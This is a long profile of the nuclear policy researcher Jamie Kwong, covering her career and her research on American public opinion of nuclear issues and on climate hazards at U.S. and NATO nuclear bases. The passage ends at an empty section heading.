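# Jamie Kwong: career and research on nuclear policy

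## Education, early posts and the Carnegie fellowship

Jamie Kwong is a fellow in the Nuclear Policy Program of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation in Washington, and holds a doctorate in War Studies from King's College London. She has written about what Americans think of nuclear weapons, the damage climate change could do to nuclear bases, and the treaties and talks through which governments try to limit nuclear dangers. AI is at most a small part of her published work, and her current Carnegie biography, *Jamie Kwong*, does not list it among her areas of expertise.

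### Deterrence, the NPT and the P5 Process

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation that the attacker believes would follow. Sophie McCormack, an analyst at the British think tank BASIC, found that MPs in the 2016 parliamentary debate on renewing Trident, Britain's submarine-based nuclear weapon system, repeatedly confused "nuclear deterrence", which is a process, with "the nuclear deterrent", which is a set of weapons. In a paper included in *The 2019 UK PONI Papers* (Dudin and Wiley, 2019), McCormack argues that this confusion leads politicians to assume that owning the weapons is enough. The distinction also matters for reading Kwong, because a flood at an air base harms the deterrent directly but weakens deterrence only if an adversary comes to doubt that retaliation would follow.

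The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the main legal barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Most states have agreed under it not to acquire them, and the five nuclear states it recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have promised to pursue disarmament. These five are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council, or the "P5", and their series of talks on nuclear matters is called the P5 Process. North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons, does not take part in those talks.

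The five states that promised to negotiate away their nuclear weapons still rely on them for deterrence. Kwong entered the field hoping to abolish nuclear weapons and has since worked both on projects with that aim and on projects meant to make deterrence work better.

### The University of Southern California

Kwong took concurrent degrees at the University of Southern California (USC): a BA in International Relations and an MA in Public Diplomacy, the study of how governments communicate with foreign publics. In an interview about a 2022 grant, she told Ploughshares, a foundation that funds work on nuclear dangers, that her interest in nuclear policy came from a summer course in Washington. The teacher, Wayne Glass, had students meet policymakers from the White House and the Pentagon, people on Capitol Hill, researchers and people from industry.

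North Korea was the first subject Kwong worked on at length. As a fellow of USC's Korean Studies Institute, she did her own research on the country's nuclear programme. In 2017–18 she was also a Presidential Fellow of the Center for the Study of the Presidency and Congress, for which she wrote an original research paper on American responses to the Chinese and North Korean nuclear programmes. According to USC, the paper won the David M. Abshire Award for the most outstanding paper by an international fellow.

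Kwong held two government internships in the same years. At the State Department she worked in the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, in the office that deals with terrorism involving weapons of mass destruction. In the House of Representatives she worked for the Foreign Affairs Committee's subcommittee on Asia and the Pacific. Paisley (2017), in *USC Dornsife senior named 2018 Marshall Scholar*, described both internships and reported that Kwong was one of 40 undergraduates chosen nationally for the Schaeffer Fellows, a government service programme. According to Carnegie, she also interned at the Central Intelligence Agency before finishing her studies, but it gives no year. Paisley did not mention this internship in December 2017, so it may have come later, though a short university news story is weak evidence of that.

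Paisley was writing about Kwong's Marshall Scholarship, which pays for American graduates to study at British universities. Kwong was one of 44 recipients for 2018 and planned to use it for a doctorate at King's. She said she chose Britain because she thought it had made some of the greatest unilateral advances towards disarmament among the nuclear states, and she wanted to talk to its policymakers while writing her dissertation. Her long-term aim was "global zero", the elimination of all nuclear weapons, and she imagined pursuing it through the State Department, the Department of Energy, think tanks and non-governmental organisations. These aims, which she described as a student nine years ago, explain the direction of her early career better than the positions she has taken since.

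### London: RUSI and King's

By the end of 2018 Kwong was working on her doctorate while employed as a research assistant at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. The date comes from *A Warning About Warming*, her RUSI blog post about nuclear installations in the Arctic, which a footnote in her later conference paper dates to 11 December 2018. At RUSI she worked on strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear state sees an advantage in striking first, and on disarmament verification, which means checking a state's claim to have given up warheads.

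She also supported the UK Project on Nuclear Issues (UK PONI), a RUSI network for people starting careers in the field. Dudin and Wiley, who edited its 2019 conference papers, described UK PONI as a "broad church" that tries to bring together the deterrence and disarmament communities, as well as technical and policy people. The volume fits that description, with papers on tactical weapons in South Asia, reactor financing, the treaty to ban nuclear weapons and, in Kwong's case, climate change and deterrence. Her interest in that subject so predates her Carnegie post by almost three years.

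Kwong's second assistant post was at King's, in the Centre for Science and Security Studies, under Heather Williams. It seems to have followed the RUSI job, because a European Leadership Network profile from Kwong's doctoral years describes the RUSI job as past and the work for Williams as current. The Marshall Scholarships' *Jamie Kwong* gives the same order. The main project concerned the P5 Process in the run-up to the tenth NPT Review Conference. Member states normally hold these conferences every five years to review the treaty.

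Kwong helped organise and run Track 2 and Track 1.5 workshops for it. Track 2 meetings bring together researchers and other people outside government. Track 1.5 meetings also include officials, who attend informally and can speak more freely than in a negotiation. The series ended with a civil society event at the meeting of senior P5 officials in London in 2020. When Ploughshares asked Kwong about the most memorable project of her career, she chose this one because it had shown her first-hand what contact between governments and outside experts can do. This is a participant's judgement, and it does not establish whether the workshops changed anything the five governments did.

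Kwong's other work for Williams covered the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a 2017 agreement that bans the weapons outright and that the nuclear-armed states reject. It also covered how social media affects the escalation of conflicts. Another project was on transatlantic deterrence, the joint effort of the United States and its European allies to deter an attack on Europe, which depends heavily on an American promise to defend those allies with nuclear weapons if necessary. The subject later became more prominent in Kwong's work.

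Kwong's doctoral project narrowed over time. In the 2018 blog post, her subject was public engagement with nuclear issues in the United States and Europe. A year later, in the UK PONI volume, it was how much the public knows about nuclear weapons. By October 2021, it was American public opinion of the nuclear weapons programme of North Korea, which she had also studied as an undergraduate.

### The move to Carnegie

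Kwong joined Carnegie in 2021, before finishing her doctorate. The best evidence is the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Seminar*, a set of biographies from October 2021 that lists her as the Stanton Pre-Doctoral Fellow in Carnegie's Nuclear Policy Program and a doctoral candidate at King's. The foundation pays for young researchers to spend time at established centres of nuclear policy research. The document lists twelve fellows at institutions such as Harvard, Stanford and the RAND Corporation, and Kwong is the only one at Carnegie.

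Three others in the group went to the Security Studies Program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Burns (2021) welcomed them there as that year's fellows on 6 October, in *Stanton Fellows 2021-2022*, so the whole group belongs to the 2021–22 academic year. Neither Carnegie nor the foundation gives a start date, but autumn 2021 is a safe estimate.

The Carnegie Endowment's call for applicants for 2025–26, *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowship*, offered at most one person a full-time, salaried position in Washington, to prepare them to lead policy-relevant research on deterrence, disarmament, arms control, nonproliferation or nuclear energy. The terms may have differed in 2021. Kwong stayed on after the fellowship. When she spoke to Ploughshares about the 2022 grant, she was already a fellow in the programme, without the Stanton title, and still a doctoral candidate. She completed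 the doctorate later, and Carnegie lists it without a year. The grant paid for the research behind Kwong (2023), *How Climate Change Challenges the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent*, her best-known Carnegie paper. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy, so the arguments in that paper and the later ones are Kwong's own.

There is no sign that Kwong's post had changed by December 2026. Carnegie's current biography lists her as a fellow, and her most recent dated work, *A Nuclear Odyssey at Sea* (Kwong and Dalton, 2026), appeared on Carnegie's site on 24 August 2026.

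### The Deterrence Futures Fellowship

Since 2025 Kwong has held the Deterrence Futures Fellowship alongside the Carnegie job. The fellowship is an unpaid, non-residential professional development programme for people with three to seven years of relevant experience. It is run by the UK Nuclear Deterrence Network, a consortium of RUSI, King's College London and the University of Leicester. RUSI's *UK Nuclear Deterrence Network* lists Kwong in the 2025–27 cohort. According to RUSI's *New Consortium Launch UK Nuclear Deterrence Network*, the programme lasts 18 months and applications opened on 11 June 2025, so it was probably still running in December 2026.

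Fellows meet senior officials and outside experts, visit sites and work through scenario exercises, in which they decide how to respond to an imagined crisis as it unfolds. The syllabus covers the foundations of British and allied deterrence, escalation management, Russian and Chinese forces, and how deterrence interacts with disarmament efforts. It also covers "emerging and disruptive technologies", a term nuclear specialists usually use to include AI and cyber capabilities, but this doesn't show that Kwong has researched them. Each fellow is expected to write policy briefs on the network's areas of interest by the end of the programme.

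The UK Ministry of Defence supports the project through its Nuclear Deterrence Fund, a pilot scheme meant to widen British expertise and build a body of research that supports deterrence policy. The ministry is also responsible for the forces under study, which matters when judging anything the fellows publish under the network's name. Its support probably has little influence on Kwong herself, since the fellowship is unpaid and RUSI asks fellows to bring a broad range of viewpoints and voice disagreements. The cohort includes academics, military officers and government staff, with at least one fellow from the Ministry of Defence and one from AWE, which makes Britain's warheads.

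### From Korea to the Atlantic

The Carnegie Endowment has published two versions of Kwong's biography. The older *Jamie Kwong* lists her research focus as nonproliferation, the Korean Peninsula and multilateral bodies such as the P5 Process. The current version lists transatlantic deterrence first and omits the Korean Peninsula. It also adds recent work on the responsible stewardship of naval nuclear propulsion, which is the use of a reactor to power a ship or submarine, whether or not the vessel carries nuclear weapons. Both versions mention the NPT, the P5 Process and her research on climate change. Another copy of *Jamie Kwong*, on Carnegie's regional site for China, still has the Korean wording and appears not to have been updated.

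The switch happened between November 2024, the date of the newest article listed with the older biography, and June 2026, when Defense One's *Jamie Kwong* (2026) already put transatlantic deterrence first. RUSI's *Jamie Kwong* has a third wording, which includes transatlantic deterrence but neither Korea nor naval propulsion. It dates from the second half of 2025 or later, because it introduces her as a Deterrence Futures Fellow. If RUSI took its text from Carnegie, as the near-identical phrasing suggests, Carnegie removed Korea first and added naval propulsion later.

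The older biography lagged behind Kwong's work, as biographies tend to, so this change may mean less than it seems to. Of the ten newest items listed with that biography, dated July 2023 to November 2024, six are about climate change and nuclear weapons. Only one, a *Foreign Affairs* article on Russia's closer ties with North Korea, is mainly about Korea. Once she had finished her dissertation, the Korean label described her training better than her output. Transatlantic deterrence was not a new interest either, since she had worked on it for Williams as a doctoral student. Carnegie still lists East Asia among her areas of expertise, along with Western Europe.

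Naval propulsion is the new subject in Kwong's research. The August 2026 commentary with Toby Dalton extends this work to civilian nuclear power at sea, namely floating power plants and nuclear-powered merchant ships.

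## Surveys of what Americans think about nuclear weapons

Kwong chose public opinion as her doctoral subject, even though officials decide nuclear policy and voters rarely name it as the most important problem facing their country. In *A Case for Understanding Public Nuclear Knowledge* (2020), a presentation for the Project on Nuclear Issues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, she argued for studying what the public knows about nuclear weapons.

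Kwong (2021) explained her reasoning at more length a year later, in a talk at Oxford. She distinguished poll questions that test knowledge from those that measure attention to an issue or support for a policy. Knowledge questions, such as which country Kim Jong Il led, are rare. Without them it is hard to tell whether someone who opposes a treaty has a view of it or is guessing. Kwong therefore wanted pollsters to describe the nuclear ban treaty before asking about it, and to do so neutrally, because a slanted description pushes people towards an answer. She was particularly wary of polls by advocacy organisations, which have an interest in the result.

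Small changes in wording affect answers even in neutral polls. Kwong noted that Americans generally see North Korea as a greater threat when the question mentions nuclear weapons. *What do Americans really think about conflict with nuclear North Korea?* (2019), a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, criticised a 2017 Gallup question about "military action" as vague because it did not specify whether the action would be limited or all-out, and conventional or nuclear.

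In *The Public and Pyongyang* (2021), a memo for a seminar of Stanton fellows, Kwong argues that public attitudes narrow a leader's options and make some policies hard to keep, though she accepts that nuclear issues are unlikely to decide elections. Her main example is the 1994 Agreed Framework, an American agreement with North Korea meant to stop its nuclear weapons programme. The Clinton administration failed to win broad public support for it. According to Kwong, this emboldened the Republican Congress to withhold and delay the money needed to carry it out, and later gave the Bush administration political cover to abandon it. The example is plausible, but it is a single case, and a Congress that disliked the agreement might have withheld the money even if the public had supported it.

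### The dissertation on North Korea

Kwong's dissertation, *The Public and Proliferation*, examines how and why American attitudes towards North Korea's nuclear programme changed between 1990 and 2020. Pollsters had asked about North Korea many times, but irregularly and in different words. She collected more than 1,200 questions from 500 surveys in the Roper Center's archive of American polls and sorted them by the attitude each one measured.

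To turn these into a continuous record, she used the dyad ratios algorithm, which the political scientist James Stimson developed to track the general "public mood". The algorithm compares answers to the same question at different dates, so it can use the changes in each series even if pollsters' wording leads to different levels of support. It gives more weight to questions whose results move with the others and estimates values for the missing periods. The reliability of those estimates depends on the surrounding polls. Kwong pointed out at Oxford that pollsters follow the news, so there is least evidence about public opinion when North Korea is not in the news.

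She combined the long record with case studies of public reactions to three North Korean nuclear tests, and used more than 500 news articles to examine how media coverage may have shaped those reactions. She described, for example, a sharp rise in 2017 in the share of Americans who saw North Korea as a very serious threat. North Korea tested an intercontinental ballistic missile that July and a nuclear weapon in September. Kwong called this a correlation, and the polls alone cannot show that the tests caused the rise.

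The thesis won one of the university's Outstanding Thesis Prizes in the June 2023 round. External examiners nominate theses for the prize and two senior university officials judge them, according to King's College London's *Congratulations to the second round of winners* (2024). Kwong's examiners were Andrew Futter and Michal Onderco, who has also run surveys on nuclear attitudes. In the same announcement, Kwong described her contribution as an original framework for assessing how various factors shape public responses to proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states.

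### How a survey experiment isolates a message

Polls taken after a nuclear test cannot separate the effect of the test from the effects of news coverage or politicians' statements about it. A survey experiment avoids this problem by giving randomly chosen groups different information and comparing their answers.

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher randomly divides 1,000 people into two groups of 500. Support for a treaty is 50% in the group that reads nothing and 42% in the group that reads that inspectors could not detect cheating. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, party and everything else, so the argument is the likely cause of the 8-point gap. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6 points between groups of this size. With 250 people in each group, that figure would be about 9 points, so an 8-point gap would be inconclusive.

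Researchers can learn more from a small sample by asking the same people before and after they read the argument. But some people change their answers simply because they are asked twice. If support in the invented survey fell from 50% to 42% among those who read the argument, and from 50% to 47% among those who read nothing, the argument would account for 5 points of the 8-point fall.

### "Messaging and the Bomb"

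In *Messaging and the Bomb*, Kwong (2024) used the before-and-after method to test elite messaging, meaning statements by politicians, officials or experts that may shape public opinion. The article appeared in *The Nonproliferation Review* on 19 April 2024, but the fieldwork ran from 14 to 22 January 2022, during her Stanton fellowship. The polling company YouGov interviewed 1,143 members of its online panel, then used matching to narrow them to a nationally representative sample of 1,000, with a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points.

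The survey covered two agreements, the 2015 Iran nuclear deal and AUKUS. Under the Iran deal, Iran accepted strict, verified limits on its nuclear activities in exchange for relief from some international sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran resumed activities it had frozen. AUKUS, announced in September 2021, is a security partnership in which the United Kingdom and the United States are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The submarines will not carry nuclear weapons, but their reactors will use uranium that could be made into weapons, and this uranium will be outside the normal system of international inspection. Some specialists fear that other countries could use the precedent as cover for a weapons programme.

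All respondents read a short description of each agreement and said whether they supported it, opposed it or didn't know. They then read one argument for it and one against, rated how convincing each was, and gave their opinion again. Random assignment determined which of four kinds of argument they saw:

- **Nature of the agreement.** For Iran, the deal lengthens the time needed to make bomb material, but most of its limits expire after 10 to 15 years.
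- **Alliances.** European allies support the Iran deal and Israel opposes it. On AUKUS, Taiwan welcomes the partnership and France called it a "stab in the back".
- **Security.** The Iran deal stops an adversary from getting the bomb, but ignores its missiles and its support for terrorism.
- **Trust.** Inspectors can check what Iran does, but its violations since 2019 show how easily it can undo the limits.

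Kwong did not attribute the arguments to any American politician or party, because she wanted to test their content. The table gives the change between the first and second answers, in percentage points. Some rows do not add up to zero because of rounding.

| Arguments shown | Iran deal: support | Iran deal: oppose | Iran deal: don't know | AUKUS submarines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of the agreement | −8 | +2 | +6 | No significant change |
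| Alliances | −4 | +5 | −1 | Support −4, oppose 0, don't know +4 |
| Security | −9 | +5 | +4 | No significant change |
| Trust | −7 | +1 | +5 | No significant change |

Every kind of argument produced a statistically significant change in views of the Iran deal, and support fell by 7 points on average. Support remained higher than opposition in all four groups. Most supporters who changed their answer moved to "don't know" rather than to opposition. In the group that read about the nature of the agreement, for example, 70% of initial supporters kept their view, 23% became unsure and 7% came to oppose the deal.

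Opponents of the deal were generally less likely than supporters to change their answer. Depending on the group, 16% to 20% of opponents did so, compared with 23% to 30% of supporters. Participants' ratings of the arguments help to explain the difference. Among initial supporters who read the security arguments, 63% found the case against the deal at least somewhat convincing, while 75% of initial opponents found the case for it unconvincing. The trust arguments were most effective with opponents, 10% of whom switched to supporting the deal.

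Kwong also tested whether the four kinds of argument differed in their effect on views of the Iran deal, and found no significant difference. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 250 people, too few to rule out differences of several points.

On AUKUS, only the alliance arguments had a significant effect, which was to make some supporters and opponents unsure. Many respondents may have known too little to engage with the debate. 51% said they did not follow the initiative "at all closely", compared with 37% for the Iran deal. Kwong concluded that messages about the submarines confuse people more than they persuade them.

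### How far the results can be trusted

The main weakness is that everyone in the sample read arguments before answering again, so the survey cannot show how much of the change would have happened anyway. Kwong reports that 24% of respondents changed their answer on the Iran deal, and the same share of the alliance group did so on AUKUS. Some of these people were probably wavering or answering carelessly. This matters more for the detailed figures on who switched than for the average fall in support for the Iran deal, since random changes in both directions would partly cancel out, and support fell in every group.

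The alliance result on AUKUS needs more caution. Kwong treats it as some evidence that different kinds of message have different effects, because one change was significant and three were not. That does not establish that the alliance arguments worked better than the others, which would require comparing the groups directly. The alliance arguments, unlike the others, also named governments that held each view. Respondents may have been reacting to France or Taiwan more than to alliances themselves, although Kwong tried to leave out the messengers.

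Messages had more effect on views of the Iran deal, the better-known issue, than on views of AUKUS. Kwong considers this perhaps her most broadly useful finding for policymakers, and suggests that familiarity helps people engage with an argument. But the Iran deal also involves an adversary and divides Republicans from Democrats far more than AUKUS did at the time, and two cases are not enough to tell which of these differences explains the result.

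Kwong found that better-educated respondents changed their minds less often on both issues. This pattern is consistent and seems believable, but some of the subgroup results are based on very few people. The most striking figure, that 62% of those without a high school degree changed their view of AUKUS, comes from a small part of one group of about 250, so it is too unreliable to use.

Kwong acknowledges several limits of the survey. In everyday life, people rarely hear both sides, they hear different kinds of argument together, and who makes an argument may influence them more than its content. She also notes that the results may not apply to other countries. The survey reflects opinion at a time when negotiators were still trying to revive the Iran deal and the AUKUS partners had not yet announced how they would deliver the submarines.

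### Other surveys, and the step to policy

Other experiments support Kwong's basic finding that messages can change nuclear attitudes. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, surveyed 1,219 Americans and found that both US government criticism of the treaty and information about social groups' views could shift opinion. According to Kwong's account of the study, security arguments and complaints about weak enforcement reduced support more than an appeal to the norms of the NPT. So the content of a message can matter, at least when it comes from one side and respondents know who is speaking. But in her Oxford talk, Kwong described related work in Japan, where support for the ban treaty stayed fairly high after people read their government's objections.

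Kim and Huffmon (2025), in *Costs of Extended Deterrence and US Public Support for South Korea’s Nuclearization*, found that Americans became more supportive of South Korea acquiring nuclear weapons when told of the direct danger North Korea's arsenal poses to the continental United States. In Kwong's AUKUS research, by contrast, security arguments about Australia, another ally, had no significant effect. The two results need not conflict, because a direct threat to the respondent's own country is easier to grasp than a regional arms race, and Kwong's respondents also read a counter-argument.

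None of these surveys shows what Americans would think in a crisis. Kwong's respondents took a median of 8 minutes and 41 seconds to complete the whole questionnaire, so they gave their second answer within minutes of the argument. Horschig (2021), in *Israeli Public Opinion on The Use of Nuclear Weapons*, listed this as a weakness of her own experiment, whose effects might last only minutes or hours. In a real crisis people would hear the same messages for days, many of them from a president they already trust or distrust, and the source could matter a great deal. *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (Peace Science Digest, 2022) describes an experiment by Koch and Wells in which Americans were more willing to back a nuclear attack if the decision was the president's. Vivid information about the consequences reduced their support.

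Some experimental evidence suggests that public opinion affects policymakers. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports a survey experiment on British parliamentarians and on government employees in Britain and the United States. Participants were significantly more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear adversary when the public supported it. This fits Kwong's claim that opinion shapes what leaders consider possible, although the question was hypothetical.

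Officials do not necessarily respond to arguments as the public does. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear systems, cites a review of 162 paired experiments in which almost 90% of effects did not differ in size between the public and elites. But it also cites three studies that found relatively large gaps between the two groups on nuclear issues. Kwong's survey is therefore better evidence about how officials might talk to the public than about what would persuade officials. She advised supporters of the Iran deal to answer their critics and focus on people without a firm view, though she doubted that either would achieve much in such a partisan debate.

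## Assessments of climate hazards at nuclear bases

Kwong studied public opinion before researching climate threats to the roads, docks and runways that keep nuclear weapons usable. She told Ploughshares that other researchers had studied the environmental effects of a nuclear detonation and the use of nuclear energy against climate change, but had paid less attention to how climate change could affect nuclear arsenals. Ploughshares awarded her a grant in 2022 through its Equity Rises initiative, which supports more diverse voices in the field. Interviews with nuclear and climate experts, policymakers and affected communities were central to the project.

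Kwong published the resulting paper, *How Climate Change Challenges the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent*, on 10 July 2023. She thanks experts and officials for their help, but bases her argument almost entirely on public documents, maps and climate models. Readers can therefore check the argument, though it leaves out any classified preparations.

### The triad and Kwong's method

The nuclear triad consists of the land-based missiles, submarines and bombers that the United States can use to deliver nuclear weapons. The missiles can launch promptly, the submarines are the most likely to survive an attack because they are hard to find, and the bombers offer more flexible ways to strike.

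Kwong chose one base for each part of the triad and used public sources to work out what it does. She then applied a milder and a more severe climate projection for both the middle and the later part of the century, which gave four scenarios for each base. She presents these as possible futures, not predictions. The two periods roughly match the midlife and retirement of the submarines, missiles and bombers that the United States is developing to replace its current ones.

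| Base | Part of the triad | Main projection | Measure Kwong suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kings Bay, Georgia | Submarines | Global sea level 3.3 or 6.6 feet (1 or 2 metres) higher in 2100 than in 2000, with local flood maps for 2050 and 2080 | Reinforce the road that carries missiles and lengthen its bridges |
| Minot, North Dakota | Land-based missiles | Days above 90°F (32°C) rise from 9 a year in 1976–2005 to 28–33 in 2035–64 and 35–59 in 2070–99 | Protect access roads before floods damage them |
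| Whiteman, Missouri | Bombers | Days above 90°F rise from 35 a year in 1976–2005 to 75–84 in 2035–64 and 86–114 in 2070–99 | Consider raising the low parts of the runway |

The smaller number in each temperature range is based on lower greenhouse gas emissions. *Climate Change Poses a Hidden Challenge to NATO Nuclear Deterrence* (Kwong, Bartoux and colleagues, 2024) later described the higher-emissions pathway as unlikely and the lower one as optimistic. The most likely outcome is therefore somewhere in between.

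### Kings Bay, from flood to deterrence

Naval Submarine Base Kings Bay is the home port of six submarines that carry nuclear missiles. It is one of only two American bases that can fully support such submarines, and the other is on the Pacific coast.

Kwong maps the combined hazard of rising seas and annual flooding. She leaves out storm surge because the frequency of extreme storms is hard to project. According to a footnote, the 1-metre rise has only a 5% probability by 2100 if the world warms by 3°C, but Kwong notes that this scenario stays close to the observed trend until about 2085, which is later than the last date on her maps. The 2-metre rise has a probability below 1% even at 5°C of warming. She includes it because scientists do not yet fully understand some processes that could speed up the rise.

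The most exposed part of the base is the road between the complex where crews presumably assemble the submarines' Trident missiles and the wharves where they load them. Satellite images show that it is the only main route between the two, and it crosses a river on two bridges. In all four scenarios, water covers part of the road and threatens the bridges, while the dry dock and the training building stay mostly clear.

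A fully assembled Trident weighs more than 130,000 pounds (59 tonnes), 1.6 times the federal limit for interstate highways, so the road has to be unusually strong. If it became impassable, missile servicing would fall behind and a submarine might leave port late. A severe hurricane could also push enough sediment into the shallow channel to trap submarines in port or keep them out. Crews can change over at sea, but the submarine has to surface, which makes it easier to detect. Routine maintenance, which averages 35 days after each patrol, has to wait until the submarine is back in port.

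Kwong concludes that disruption at Kings Bay could make the most survivable part of the triad more vulnerable. This is the least certain step in her argument, because submarines already on patrol do not need the road and she does not estimate how long it would have to stay closed before the Navy missed a patrol. She acknowledges that public sources do not make clear how often the missiles need servicing. A long closure could be worse for Britain, which draws its Trident missiles from a shared stock at Kings Bay and has no other nuclear forces.

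The concern about sediment has independent support. Navy officials expect annual dredging of the channel, now about 1 million cubic yards, to double by 2050 because of sea level rise, according to DredgeWire's *Group examining dredging dilemma at Kings Bay* (2024).

### Hurricanes at Kings Bay

In August 2023, a month after the paper came out, Hurricane Idalia struck parts of Florida, Georgia and the Carolinas. Kwong argued in *Kings Bay Nuclear Submarine Hub Dodged a Bullet Named Hurricane Idalia*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that September, that the storm had put the base's nuclear mission at risk. Her wider point, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) summarised it, was that shovels and sandbags are not enough to protect nuclear facilities as hurricanes and floods worsen.

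A near miss is evidence that hurricanes threaten Kings Bay, but it doesn't show how much damage a direct hit would do, and the storms of 2024 leave the same uncertainty. In *How climate change could disrupt the construction and operations*, a *Bulletin* analysis that cites Kwong, Maloney (2025) reports that Hurricanes Helene and Milton each forced the base to send home all nonessential personnel. Staff at the submarine training facility stayed away for five days during Helene. Helene brought down trees, but satellite images showed no substantial flooding from either hurricane. By contrast, Hurricane Michael caused $4.7 billion of damage at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida in 2018.

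The Union of Concerned Scientists' earlier assessment of Kings Bay, *On the Front Lines of Rising Seas*, covers storm surge, which Kwong's maps leave out. It estimates that a Category 1 hurricane, the weakest kind, would flood as much of the base in 2100 as a Category 2 hurricane would today.

### Minot and Whiteman

Minot Air Force Base is responsible for about 135 nuclear missiles, spread among 150 underground silos across 8,500 square miles. Kwong is concerned that warmer weather could melt the winter snow faster and flood the roads, many of them unpaved, that lead to the silos. Helicopters could still bring in crews but cannot carry the heavy equipment that missile maintenance requires. A weapon could become unreliable if crews could not replace a short-lived warhead part on time.

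The temperature projection is weak evidence for this hazard because days above 90°F come mostly in summer, after the snow has gone. Annual precipitation is also projected to barely change, from 17 inches to 17 or 18. Kwong accepts that extreme floods are too uncertain to model decades ahead. She also points out that federal flood maps cover only part of the missile field, and that the maps for the county around the base date from 2000.

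The 2011 flood of the Souris River is better evidence. It drove more than a thousand of the base's personnel from their homes in the nearby city and reportedly cut off seven silos, fewer than 5% of those at Minot. The base itself escaped significant damage. The flood therefore supports Kwong's claim that crews could lose access to some missiles, which is much less serious than losing the whole force.

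Whiteman Air Force Base is the only operational base for the 20 B-2 stealth bombers. When Kwong wrote, it was also the only American bomber base that stored nuclear gravity bombs. Extreme heat can limit how long pilots spend in the cockpit on the ground, and the thinner hot air makes it harder to take off with a full load of fuel and weapons. But Kwong found no clear public figure for the temperature at which a B-2 would have to carry less or stay on the ground.

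The Air Force severely limits activity on "black flag" days, when the wet-bulb globe temperature, a measure of heat stress, reaches 90°F. Scientific American's article on the paper, *Climate Change Threatens U.S. Nuclear Strike Capability*, treated the threshold as an ordinary air temperature of 90°F, which made the heat risk look more certain than it is. Because the two measures are different, the number of black-flag days at Whiteman could differ greatly from the number of hot days in the table.

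Flash floods are the other hazard at Whiteman, which has a single runway. Kwong's projections show days of very heavy rain increasing from 6 a year to 8 or 9. She cites as a precedent a 2019 flood at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, where nine aircraft left before water covered about a quarter of the runway. Even if Whiteman's bombers escaped in time, their bombs would stay behind. Kwong calls Whiteman the hardest of the three bases to assess and says the consequences there are perhaps the most hypothetical.

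### NATO's nuclear air bases

In February 2024 Kwong and colleagues extended the analysis to Europe, where the United States reportedly keeps about 100 nuclear bombs at six air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Five of the bases also host dual-capable aircraft, which can carry conventional or nuclear weapons. The sixth, Incirlik in Turkey, has no aircraft assigned to deliver its bombs.

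Southern bases face more heat and a higher risk of fire. By late century, under medium emissions, Incirlik would have nearly 17 more days of high fire danger a year than in 1970–2005, and Ghedi in Italy nearly 6 more. The region around Ghedi and Aviano, the other Italian base, would have 50 to 75 days a year above 30°C, compared with 32 in 1986–2005. Smoke from a nearby fire could keep personnel indoors and make it hard to fly the aircraft out.

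The flood projection is less convincing. Under medium-high emissions, Volkel in the Netherlands could receive about 39 millimetres more rain a year in 2020–39 than its historical average of 777, an increase of 5%. Kwong and colleagues reason that extremes grow as the average rises. That is sensible as a general rule, but an annual total cannot show how likely a flash flood is at one airfield.

The article also describes a flood at Incirlik in 2019, when nearly 250 millimetres of rain fell in two days. The flood disabled the water treatment plant and left personnel without clean water for almost 24 hours, but the vaults that hold the bombs appear to have been unaffected. The article acknowledges that no single climate hazard is likely to affect all six bases seriously, and that NATO can also rely on American, British and French long-range forces.

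Kwong and colleagues found that NATO's public climate assessments do not consider its nuclear aircraft. They recommend studying each base under medium and medium-high emissions scenarios, instead of relying mainly on the worst case, and updating the results regularly. Possible protections include floodwalls, fire-resistant vegetation and better insulation for the vaults.

### Would deterrence weaken?

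Kwong's best-supported claim is that nuclear bases are exposed to climate hazards. Floods have already cut off silos at Minot and closed part of a runway at Offutt. The claim that deterrence would weaken is an inference, since neither the 2023 paper nor the NATO article offers evidence about what adversaries would conclude. Kwong usually writes about the "deterrence mission", meaning the ability to carry out a certain kind of strike. A base could fall short of this for a week without any foreign government concluding that the United States could not retaliate.

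The triad's spare capacity makes such a conclusion less likely, as Kwong largely acknowledges. She notes that Minot is one of three missile bases with 450 silos between them, and that the Air Force plans to spread its new B-21 bombers across three bases and increase the number of bomber bases that can store their nuclear weapons from one to five. In a July 2023 *Foreign Policy* article, *The Waters Could Claim Nuclear Weapons*, she wrote that climate change is very unlikely to undermine nuclear programmes and their missions as a whole. She argues, however, that even small accidents could be devastating and that more vulnerable forces increase the risk of escalation.

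She also argues that some of the spare capacity is less useful than it looks. Aircraft can leave before a storm, but weapons storage sites cannot move. *Air Force bases along Gulf Coast relocate aircraft ahead of Hurricane Isaias* (Stassis, 2026) describes such a departure in October 2026, when bases in Florida and Mississippi prepared for the hurricane. The plans for the new Sentinel missile would reduce the launch control centres at each missile base from 15 to 8, so a flood at one of them could matter more.

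The armed forces have already made some adaptations. At Kings Bay, a 2019 award helped protect more than 11,000 acres of coast, including marshes that absorb storm surge. *Meeting the Readiness and Resilience Challenge at Naval Submarine Base Kings Bay* puts the Defense Department's share at $8 million and its partners' at $32 million. Kwong welcomes such natural defences, along with a solar plant that could provide power if a flood cut the base off from the grid. She still expects significant problems, and neither measure would raise the missile road or lengthen its bridges.

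Kwong argues that the stakes are high enough for the mere possibility of disruption to deserve attention. This is a good reason to investigate, but officials cannot use it to decide how much to spend or where. Some of her recommendations would help them decide.

### Recommendations and official responses

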